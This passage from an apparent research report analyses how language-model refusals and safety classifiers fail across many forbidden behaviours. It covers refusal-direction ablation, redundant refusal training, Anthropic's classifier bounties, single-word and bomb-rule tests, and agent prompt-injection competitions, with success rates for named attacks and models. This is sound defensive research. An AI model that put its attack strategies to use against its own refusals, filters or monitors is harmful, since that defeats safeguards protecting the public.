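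To test this, Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets then compared the copies at the point where each refused about 60% of questions. Copies trained with more varied first words tended to have a higher stable rank in their activations, and removing one direction reduced their refusals less.

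If this also holds for larger models, the number of refusal mechanisms may depend more on how developers write refusals than on how many behaviours they forbid. If developers forbid 50 more behaviours but use the same apology for all of them, the model might still have only one refusal mechanism. The evidence is thin, because the experiment used one small model and harmless questions, and it didn't test an attacker who removes several directions. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

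### Shared, separate or redundant mechanisms

A developer who could choose how a model refuses would face a trade-off. If one mechanism handles every refusal, adding behaviours to the list gives an attacker almost no extra chances, but a single break unlocks every behaviour. Giving each behaviour its own mechanism limits a break to one behaviour, but gives the attacker more mechanisms to target. The developer could also use several mechanisms that each cover every behaviour, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

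The table shows this report's calculation for an attacker who uses one template to ask for 100 behaviours. The template has a 1% chance of defeating any given mechanism, independently of the others.

| Design | Named target | At least one of 100 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for everything | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One mechanism for each behaviour | 1% | 63% | 1 in 10^200 |
| Two mechanisms, each covering everything | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

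Redundancy looks far better against every attacker except the universal one, against whom separate mechanisms work best. But redundancy's advantage depends on the two mechanisms failing independently. If one template in 1,000 defeats both, the chance of a break is at least 0.1%, rather than the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Redundancy can also increase over-refusal. If each mechanism wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, and these mistakes are independent, the model will wrongly refuse about 2% of harmless requests.

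Coalson and Hong tried to build redundancy into the refusal mechanisms of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their training method finds the direction the model uses to refuse, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Each later round finds another direction and blocks it along with the earlier ones, for ten rounds in total. They call the result "fail-closed" because the model is meant to keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism stops working.

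On Llama-3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In another version, each training round blocked only the latest direction, so the model could still fall back on earlier ones. That version also had several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all ten raised the success rate to 97%. A model can therefore have many refusal directions and still almost always comply once they are removed. This is a reason not to treat the extra directions in Qwen3 as a sign of robustness.

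However, the ten directions probably weren't ten separate defences. Only the first five were noticeably active when the model received harmful requests. PAIR and another automated attack, AutoDAN, weakened the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%, while GCG weakened all five by 10% to 15%. Every jailbreak weakened all five to some extent, so their failures aren't fully independent, but no jailbreak switched all five off.

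Averaged over six jailbreaks and five models, the attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. The difference from the best of these, latent adversarial training, was not statistically significant. However, an attack that scrambles word order still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma-2-9B.

These averages are less reassuring if the attacker would accept success on any request. PAIR succeeded on at most 4% of the 200 requests for every model, but that is still between two and eight successes on each. Some of those could be mistakes by the automated judge. If the successes are real, the training made a named-target attack much harder but did not stop a multi-target attacker who could try the whole list.

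The models also became more cautious. Coalson and Hong report that the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, but that figure combines ordinary requests with ones that only sound dangerous. Average compliance with the dangerous-sounding requests fell from 92% before the training to 80% after it. It fell from 72% to 46% on Llama-2 7B and rose slightly on Qwen2.5-14B.

### Changing one category at a time

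If refusals were separate, a developer should be able to strengthen one without affecting the rest. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to do this for five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. For each category, they identified the parts of the model that contributed most to refusal and adjusted only those, which made up less than 5% of its parameters.

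In Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment for crime raised refusals of harmful crime requests from 42% to 84%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. The table shows the effect of the same adjustment on three broader test sets.

| Test set | Refused before | Refused after the crime adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.5% | 100% |
| SORRY-Bench | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 32.0% | 83.8% |

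SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories, many of which have little to do with crime, so the adjustment must have strengthened other refusals too. Kasliwal and colleagues also found that the parts of the model involved in refusal were "substantially shared across harm categories". Their method separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but these results don't show that it can separate one kind of harm from another.

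This spillover helps developers, who can improve many refusals by working on one. It also suggests a shared mechanism that lets an attacker break many refusals at once. But the evidence comes from strengthening refusals, and the effects of weakening them might not spread in the same way.

None of these experiments produced a model with truly separate refusal mechanisms for different behaviours, so the middle row of the design table remains hypothetical for trained refusal. Classifiers outside the model come closer to this separation. Someone who disables the model's own refusals by prompting would still have to get a weapons answer past Anthropic's classifiers, but those classifiers might not block a letter of false accusations. They make little difference to an attacker who would accept either.

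## Is refusal easier to secure when fewer behaviours are forbidden?

Developers can rarely shorten the list of behaviours a model must refuse, but they can add extra defences against a few of them, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers. A narrow defence probably lets the developer state the rule more exactly and use the whole tolerance for false alarms on one kind of harm. Tests with a single forbidden word and a single forbidden behaviour suggest that these advantages aren't enough to make refusal secure.

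### Stating the rule exactly

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) divides a defence against harmful output into two steps. The developer first defines which outputs are unsafe, then enforces that definition by training the model, screening its inputs or checking its outputs. An attacker can exploit a fault in either step.

A broad definition of harm leaves more room for error. HarmBench, the standard set of harmful requests, comes with a classifier for grading replies, which Kim and colleagues tried as an output filter. On SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, it blocked 64.3% of a model's answers and cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%. A filter for toxic language alone left the scores of five models unchanged. The two filters differ in quality as well as breadth, so the comparison is only weak evidence that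 narrower definitions cause less over-refusal.

Sharma and colleagues wrote rules for a version of Anthropic's classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The rules name stages such as acquiring, producing and dispersing a chemical agent, and refer to the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A second set of rules describes what the classifiers should allow, such as questions about common medicines. Adding training examples based on these permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%, so the developers needed to define what to allow as well as what to block.

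The permitted list also includes other crimes, such as phishing and counterfeiting, so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. This makes the classifiers more precise, but the model itself must then refuse requests for help with those crimes.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a developer uses n detectors, each for a different behaviour, and each wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests. If the false alarms are independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one detector flags is

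1 − (1 − f)^n.

When Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers, one of their limits was that false alarms on a set of multi-turn conversations could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points. A developer with 100 independent detectors and an overall limit of 0.5% could allow each detector

f = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^(1/100), or about 0.005%.

To meet a limit of one false alarm in 20,000 harmless requests, the developer has to raise each detector's threshold, and the detector then misses more harmful text.

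The table shows this report's own example. It assumes that each detector scores text, that scores for harmless text follow a bell curve, and that scores for harmful text follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations.

| | One detector | 100 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms allowed for each | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | 2.58 | 3.89 |
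| Harmful text detected | 92% | 54% |
| Average attempts to get past one detector | 13 | 2 |

A longer list of forbidden behaviours therefore helps even a named-target attacker. In this example, adding 99 other behaviours to the list makes the one the attacker wants about six times easier to obtain, because the developer has to weaken its detector to keep total over-refusal the same.

The effect is much smaller if the detectors are very good. With an average gap of six standard deviations instead of four, each detector would still catch 98% of harmful text at the stricter limit. The effect also shrinks if false alarms overlap. If the same harmless requests set off every detector, each could use the full 0.5%.

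Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Their chemical-weapons version, built with the same methods, added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Four independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, would together refuse roughly 1.5% of traffic, close to the broader version's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

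Over-refusal can also be low on average but high in one field. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A narrow defence may therefore hardly affect most users but be a serious nuisance to chemists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

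### One forbidden word

Kim and colleagues tested the narrowest rule they could think of, that a model must never write the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether an output breaks this rule, so any failure must come from enforcement. They used three old open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and wrote 3,552 questions that might lead a model to use the word. Without a defence, the models avoided it in only 11% to 15% of their answers.

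The attacker knew the models' weights and how each defence worked. The first attack used GCG, the suffix search described earlier. If a defence withstood this attack, Kim and colleagues adapted the attack to it. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the word, as a range across the three models.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | GCG suffixes | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to avoid the word | 100% | 0–3.5% | not needed |
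| Further training against GCG suffixes | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing each question first | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Blocking improbable-looking text | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

The last three defences were additions to the basic training. All five looked almost perfect on ordinary questions, and three also resisted GCG suffixes on every model. A developer who stopped testing there would have thought the problem was solved.

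The defences did make working suffixes harder to find. For one model, GCG found a working suffix of 20 tokens in 100 steps before any training. After the basic training, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after further training against suffixes, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The number of steps rose 23-fold, but the attacker has to run the search only once because the same suffix works on many questions.

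Checking the output for the forbidden word before showing it to the user would have stopped every attack. Kim and colleagues conclude that output filters deserve more attention, though they take time to run and make it harder to show a reply as the model writes it.

This solution works because the rule forbids a word rather than its meaning. When asked what red and blue make, one of the trained models replied that they make a colour intermediate between the two, which obeys the rule and still conveys the information. A bomb recipe that avoids the word "bomb" is just as dangerous, so a filter for bomb recipes has to classify text by meaning, which it can get wrong.

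The Purple Problem shows that forbidding just one thing doesn't guarantee security against an attacker who has the weights. Kim and colleagues tested only one forbidden word, so their results don't show whether a ban on 100 words would be harder to enforce.

### One forbidden behaviour

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic rule, that a model must not help anyone make a bomb. A reply broke the rule only if it gave accurate technical detail well beyond a basic encyclopedia description, added something the user hadn't already supplied, and would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device. The rule did not cover guns, nuclear weapons, or devices that kill by fire or poison.

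People judged the replies, because if a program could apply the definition perfectly, a developer could use it as a filter to block every violation. However, the judges were members of the research team. In some tests they checked only a sample of the most suspicious replies, so the true success rates may be higher.

Wang and colleagues tested seven commercial models, three versions of GPT-3.5 given extra training to resist attacks, and six classifiers, all of which are now old. The attackers could see token probabilities and the instructions given to the models and classifiers, but not the weights. Each of the 16 systems failed against at least one type of attack.

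Many of the failures involved one type of improvised bomb, for which the models' safeguards were weak. The table compares the success rates of attempts to get help with this bomb and of two other attacks.

| Model | 321 known jailbreaks | PAIR | Weakly guarded device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0.03% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 0.42% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.06% | 100% |
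| GPT-3.5 with the most extra training | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The figures in the last column come from only ten replies per model, and the researchers adjusted the prompt by hand for each model, but the difference is still large. At these rates, an attacker would need about 3,300 attempts to succeed with PAIR against Claude 3 Opus, but only two or three to get help with the weakly guarded device.

This single forbidden behaviour therefore included several targets of unequal difficulty. An attacker who would accept any lethal bomb could choose the easiest target, just as an attacker with a long list of behaviours could. The extra training for GPT-3.5 used 3,725 attacks covering many kinds of harm. It stopped PAIR completely, but the trained versions still helped with the weakly guarded device in 10% to 60% of replies. Developers who strengthen only the refusals they think to test can leave this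 kind of weakness in place, however narrow the rule is.

Wang and colleagues measured the classifiers differently. For each attack, they set a classifier's threshold low enough to block every successful jailbreak, then checked how many harmless requests it refused, counting more than 5% as a failure. All five existing classifiers failed when an attack tried to mislead the classifier itself, refusing between 31% and 100% of harmless requests. One of the five, built on GPT-4o, had performed well on the weakly guarded device.

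The researchers' own classifier used GPT-4o to work through a checklist and blocked the reply if any answer was worrying. It withstood four of the five types of attack while refusing only 0.12% of harmless requests. On the set of known jailbreaks, it missed one of 321. Because the classifier gave yes-or-no answers and had no threshold to adjust, it could have blocked that jailbreak only by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues therefore scored it as refusing 100% of harmless requests on that test.

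The five existing classifiers had caught that jailbreak, so using several together might have closed the gap, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

They also put their guarded model on a public web page. Visitors found six working attacks in over 3,000 attempts, including one that involved the weakly guarded device. The researchers used these attacks to improve the classifier. At that rate, an attacker would need 500 or more attempts on average. This is strong protection compared with most models in the table, but a determined person could get past it in a few days.

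Wang and colleagues counted a defence as failed if even one attack worked, so they concluded that every defence failed. By the usual measure, the average across attacks, their own classifier blocked 99.7% of the known jailbreaks.

### Narrow defences in use

Developers have concentrated their strongest defences on a few dangerous subjects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 safety reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast classifier that finds conversations about biology and a second classifier, which takes more compute, that judges whether they are dangerous. OpenAI's later bounties for biological questions, described earlier, also concern a single field. Anthropic has published much more about how well its narrow defences withstand attacks.

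Sharma and colleagues report that its first test lasted two months. Of the 405 people invited, an estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). Nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

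This prototype was too cautious for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Some of its resistance to jailbreaks therefore came from refusing almost anything suspicious. The later chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a random 10% of the participants' queries against different defences. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The improved classifiers did better still, and their false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. They had an advantage, because nobody had designed these attacks to beat them. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a narrow defence can add a great deal to a model's general training.

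Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people spent a total of over 10,000 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed substantial changes for some questions and involved supplying part of the answer to the last one.

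The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated suspicious accounts.

The successor by Cunningham and colleagues aimed to keep this protection with less computation. The final version first checks traffic with a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced. It sends the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. The table compares four versions, using the earlier definition of a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions.

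| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks answering all eight | Traffic refused | Computing cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

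The final version clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. If it were as vulnerable per query as the two-stage version, testers would find about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find no more than one about half the time. Even if it were only as good as the oldest version, they would find no more than one about 12% of the time. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version, far fewer than on the first prototype.

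The zeros in the table also cover only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one attack got 92% to 100% of jailbroken queries past the classifier deployed on three recent Claude models. The queries were based on 25 harmful biology prompts. A narrow defence can therefore resist most people for a long time and still be open to a universal attack.

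Ten independent systems that each refuse 0.05% of traffic would together refuse about 0.5%, and 100 would refuse about 5%. By this estimate, a developer could cover several more subjects this way without refusing too much traffic, but probably not every behaviour on a list of hundreds unless the systems became more accurate or their false alarms overlapped.

### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

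When Anthropic announced the results of its first challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that fell short of the stated goal. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the model answered, and paid out $95,000 in total, although nobody got it to answer all of them. But in later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that got fewer answers, so participants had less reason to look for partial jailbreaks or report them.

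Sharma and colleagues justify the goal by citing the attacker they worry about most, the non-expert described earlier who needs help with many steps and can't check the answers. They add that this attacker needs specific detail, not just general knowledge.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a task that has N steps, all of which must succeed. With full answers, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With half the detail, it succeeds 50% of the time. The most successful participant in the challenge got full detail on six of the ten questions, so Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

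0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The table extends their example to shorter tasks.

| Steps in the task | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps, which differs from the last row because the table uses averages. They call the model illustrative. Its steps are independent and equally hard, and the attacker can't recover from a mistake by asking again.

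The calculation supports their choice of goal for long projects, where partial access is worth very little, and Willison's position for short ones. Classifiers that let through 60% of full answers achieve almost nothing if a single answer is enough to cause harm. The same is true against an expert who already knows 49 of the 50 steps and needs only one answer. The disagreement is partly about which attackers matter most, and a universal goal gives little weight to skilled people with one gap in their knowledge.

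The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal also varies. The first challenge required answers to all ten questions, while Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on a majority of questions in a subject.

### The same results under an any-one goal

The published figures allow a partial recount of how often attackers got at least one answer.

| Test | At least one question | Every question | Every question, with a universal jailbreak |
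|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge, 113 reports | more than 30 reports | none | none |
| Public challenge, 13,960 people | 339 people | 4 people | 1 |
| Final version by Cunningham and colleagues | not published | none | none |

In more than 30 reports from the first challenge, the model answered the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At least 27% of the reports therefore succeeded on the any-one score, while none succeeded on the all-targets score. The model answered the hardest question in only four reports, so even within this narrow subject, the success rate was more than seven times as high for the easiest question as for the hardest.

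Dividing the estimated 4,720 hours by these counts gives fewer than 160 hours per report that answered the easiest question and almost 1,200 per report that answered the hardest. Participants were trying to answer all ten, so someone who wanted only one answer could probably have got it faster.

Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports often succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some participants replaced a harmful question with a more innocent one that had a similar answer, and others got very long replies that happened to mention enough of the expected points. The recount may therefore exaggerate how much dangerous information people obtained.

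In the public challenge, about 2.4% of users passed at least one question and 0.03% passed all eight, so passing at least one was about 85 times as common. Users spent roughly 30 hours in total for each person who passed at least one question, and 2,500 hours for each person who passed all eight. The 30-hour figure probably overstates the effort needed to get one answer, because it includes the time that successful users spent on later questions.

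Everyone who passed any question had passed the first, which suggests that people had to take them in order. An attacker free to choose might have found an easier one. However, the first question asked about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, and Willison found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered it readily. Passing it showed that the classifiers had failed to block something on their list, but didn't bring anyone much closer to a weapon. A test that attackers can pass by getting any one question answered is informative only if each answer would do serious harm by itself.

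Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many attacks got answers to between one and five questions, so nobody can do the same recount for their systems. Two of the four versions have an all-targets score of zero, but they could have had anywhere from no partial breaks to thousands.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost rather than a pass or fail result. For each model and subject, it estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of requests. In the best-defended cases, none of the jailbreaks tested was universal, and the leaderboard estimates with 95% confidence that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The same method could estimate the cost of getting a model to answer at least one request in the subject. That cost could be many times lower, if the hours spent in Anthropic's public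 challenge are a reliable guide.

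## What do tests across many behaviours show?

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of behaviours a model must refuse while keeping the model, the training data and the attack budget the same. Existing tests show how unevenly refusals fail, but they use different models, attacks and lists of behaviours, so they don't show whether a longer list makes refusals fail more often.

### The missing experiment

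The design below is this report's own suggestion. Researchers would start with one model that has had no refusal training and a list of 1,000 behaviours. They would train four copies of the model to refuse 1, 10, 100 and all 1,000 of them. Each set would contain the smaller ones, so all four copies would have to refuse the behaviour in the first set. Every copy would then face the same total number of attacking queries, such as 10,000, and the researchers would score three goals:

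- obtaining the one behaviour that all four copies must refuse (named target)
- obtaining any behaviour on that copy's list (multi-target)
- finding one template that obtains all or nearly all of the list (universal).

If the shared behaviour became easier to obtain as the list grew, the extra behaviours would have weakened the model's refusal of it. If only the multi-target attack became easier, the attacker would be benefiting from having more behaviours to choose from.

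The training data is the hardest thing to keep equal. The copy with 1,000 behaviours gets far fewer examples of each if the total number of examples is the same, but far more training overall if the number per behaviour is the same. Researchers could run both versions. They would also have to keep over-refusal equal and check what each copy refuses outside its list, because refusal can spread to behaviours that weren't in the training data. They should repeat the experiment with different random sets of behaviours, since a single behaviour could be unusually easy or hard to elicit. None of this requires dangerous material. Labunets's experiment, described earlier, trained a small model to refuse harmless chemistry questions.

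The closest evidence comes from Burzyński and colleagues, who varied the number of behaviours the attacker trained on, not the number the target had to refuse. Their attacker was a language model that often refused to write jailbreak prompts. In 40 of 48 training runs with a single behaviour, training did not overcome these refusals, and the attacker's success rate was zero. In every run with several behaviours, the attacker learned to write the prompts, and its single-attempt success rate was at least 50%.

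A longer list can therefore help an attacker by making an automated attack easier to train. But the benefit came from overcoming the attacking model's own refusals, so it might disappear if the attacker started with a model that doesn't refuse.

### What the tests count

The older standard test sets are HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories. HarmBench is larger, but researchers use different parts of it. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 240 of its behaviours, while *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used 200. Two success rates "on HarmBench" may therefore be based on different sets of behaviours.

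The choice of behaviour list may matter little for comparing averages. Ehghaghi and colleagues ranked their models almost identically on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The choice matters more for the any-one score, which can depend on a single behaviour.

Li and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models through ordinary conversation. Up to three people separately tried to elicit each harmful behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each. The public dataset contains 537 successful conversations, including some from a separate test on biology questions. This total can count the same behaviour more than once, because people could elicit it from several models. The researchers removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before publishing the dataset.

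Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set, *MultiBreak*, which has 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 harmful requests. They merged requests from 14 earlier datasets, removed near-duplicates, and trained language models to turn the requests into conversations of two to six messages.

The second figure may be too high, because Song and colleagues' method of finding duplicates seems to count some behaviours more than once. For example, they count 406 distinct requests in the public dataset of human jailbreaks, but that dataset draws on only 240 HarmBench behaviours and 43 biology questions, or 283 in total.

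MultiBreak's success rate measures the share of jailbreak conversations that work, not the share of behaviours obtained. On GPT-4.1-mini, 75% worked on the first try according to one automated judge, and 80% according to another. These rates are high partly because Song and colleagues kept conversations that had already worked on other models. A multi-target attacker would succeed against every model they tested, so the any-one score is the same for all of them. The number of queries before the first success would be more informative.

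The weakest category can also depend on the attack. Song and colleagues found that, in the five categories where single messages succeeded least often, six-message conversations raised success by up to 44.8 percentage points. The single messages came from a different attack program, so the extra messages may not explain the whole increase. Li and colleagues found that automated attacks had more difficulty than people in eliciting harassment. A developer who uses only one attack to find the weakest category may therefore strengthen refusals in the wrong category.

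### Any of several attacks, or any of several targets

Li and colleagues report an "ensemble" score for six automated attacks, which is the share of behaviours that at least one of the six obtains. The multi-target score in this report instead measures whether a given attack obtains at least one of the behaviours.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B with three defences. RR changes the model's internal activations to stop it producing harmful text. Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan, uses a similar approach. LAT is latent adversarial training, mentioned earlier. The counts and the last two columns are calculated here from the published percentages.

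| Defence | Attack | Behaviours obtained | Mean | Any one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | AutoDAN | 1 of 240 | 0.4% | succeeds | fails |
| RR | PAIR | 13 of 240 | 5.4% | succeeds | fails |
| RR | Any of six automated attacks | 20 of 240 | 8.3% | succeeds | fails |
| RR | People | 124 of 240 | 51.7% | succeeds | fails |
| LAT | AutoDAN | 0 of 240 | 0% | fails | fails |
| LAT | People | 181 of 240 | 75.4% | succeeds | fails |
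| Cygnet | People | 169 of 240 | 70.4% | succeeds | fails |

Against RR, each of the six automated attacks elicited at least one harmful behaviour, although none had an average success rate above 5.4%. A developer could reasonably say that such a defence stops about 95% of attempts with each attack, but a multi-target attacker could still get past it with any of the six.

The same results show how the any-one score grows with the length of the list. The table gives the chance that a random subset of the 240 behaviours used against RR would have included at least one that the attack obtained.

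| Behaviours on the list | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 43% |
| 100 | 42% | over 99.9% |
| 240 | 100% | 100% |

The expected mean is the same in every row, but an attack that would usually fail on the any-one score with ten behaviours is certain to succeed with 240. The model is the same throughout and a longer list gets more attempts, so this isn't evidence that longer lists weaken refusals. An attacker who could use PAIR on only ten behaviours, picked at random, would have a 43% chance of success whether they chose them from a list of ten or of 240. The missing experiment therefore needs equal total budgets.

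Averages can also hide large differences between behaviours. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested repeated sampling and found that attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for one group of behaviours, but rarely for a long tail of others. A common statistical model that describes the success rates with a single smooth curve did not fit even the data from the first 100 attempts, so the paper made no forecast for larger numbers of attempts. When behaviours split this way, few are close to the average, and a multi-target attacker can choose to attack only the easy group.

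### Results on newer models

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against Llama 3.1 8B, then sent the same scripted conversations unchanged to stronger models. They made ten attempts at each of 159 HarmBench behaviours. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows how many behaviours ten independent attempts at each would obtain if all 159 were equally hard.

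| Model | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% (21) | 52.8% (84) | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% (17) | 35.2% (56) | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% (72) | 89.9% (143) | 99.8% |

The actual ten-try rates are well below those in the last column, which suggests that difficulty varies a lot between behaviours on these models too. Some of the gap could also come from attempts at the same behaviour being similar, since similar attempts tend to fail together.

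The ten-try rate counts a behaviour as obtained if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it measures the effect of retrying the same behaviour, not of switching between behaviours. A multi-target attacker who picked behaviours at random and tried each once would need, on average, about eight conversations of several messages each to succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, nine against GPT-5-mini and two against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates depend on an automated judge, which may have counted some harmless replies as successes.

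The gaps between models changed with the list of requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini had nearly equal one-try rates on HarmBench, but on AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, their rates were 27.9% and 3.8%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was about twice its HarmBench rate, while GPT-5-mini's was about a third of its own.

Song and colleagues also tested nine other attack methods, which got Claude Opus 4.6 to produce between 3.1% and 40.9% of the HarmBench behaviours within ten tries. All ten methods, including their own, succeeded on the any-one score and failed on the all-targets score, despite very different averages.

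*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers more recent models and uses a different unit. It divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, so a request that the testers tried in several ways counts several times. On two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 2.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, 5.8% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

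At those rates, an attacker choosing attempts at random would need about 37, 17 and 12 attempts on average to get one success. The rates don't show how many different requests succeeded. A hundred successes could come from a hundred requests, or from a few that each succeeded in many ways.

### Competitions with AI agents

Public competitions give attackers more time and a reason to be inventive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran, in which participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. Agents are models that can use tools such as email or a patient database. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records.

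The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored a later competition on the same platform. The competition covered indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results for 13 models and 37 behaviours. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants.

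That is 3.2% of the 271,588 conversations, or 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging. These are shares of conversations and attacks, not of behaviours. The second is four times as high because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

The total averages about 234 successes per behaviour, or 18 for each combination of model and behaviour. These averages don't show how evenly the successes were spread, so attackers could have obtained one behaviour thousands of times and another never. Gray Swan ran further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so future results could show whether the same behaviours remain the easiest to obtain as models change.

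### Counting computation instead of attempts

A success rate after ten queries doesn't account for some queries needing more computation than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations performed by the attack, the target model and the judge. Their main measure is the average computation per behaviour by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the behaviours. They tested small open models with up to ten queries per behaviour.

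Some attacks need far more computation than others. GCG, the suffix search described earlier, tries 128 changes at every step. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it needed about 400 trillion operations per behaviour to reach the halfway point, while an attack that picks from eight templates needed 23 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against this model as against the smallest Qwen2.5, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker would choose the templates, so the larger model's extra resistance to GCG gives little protection.

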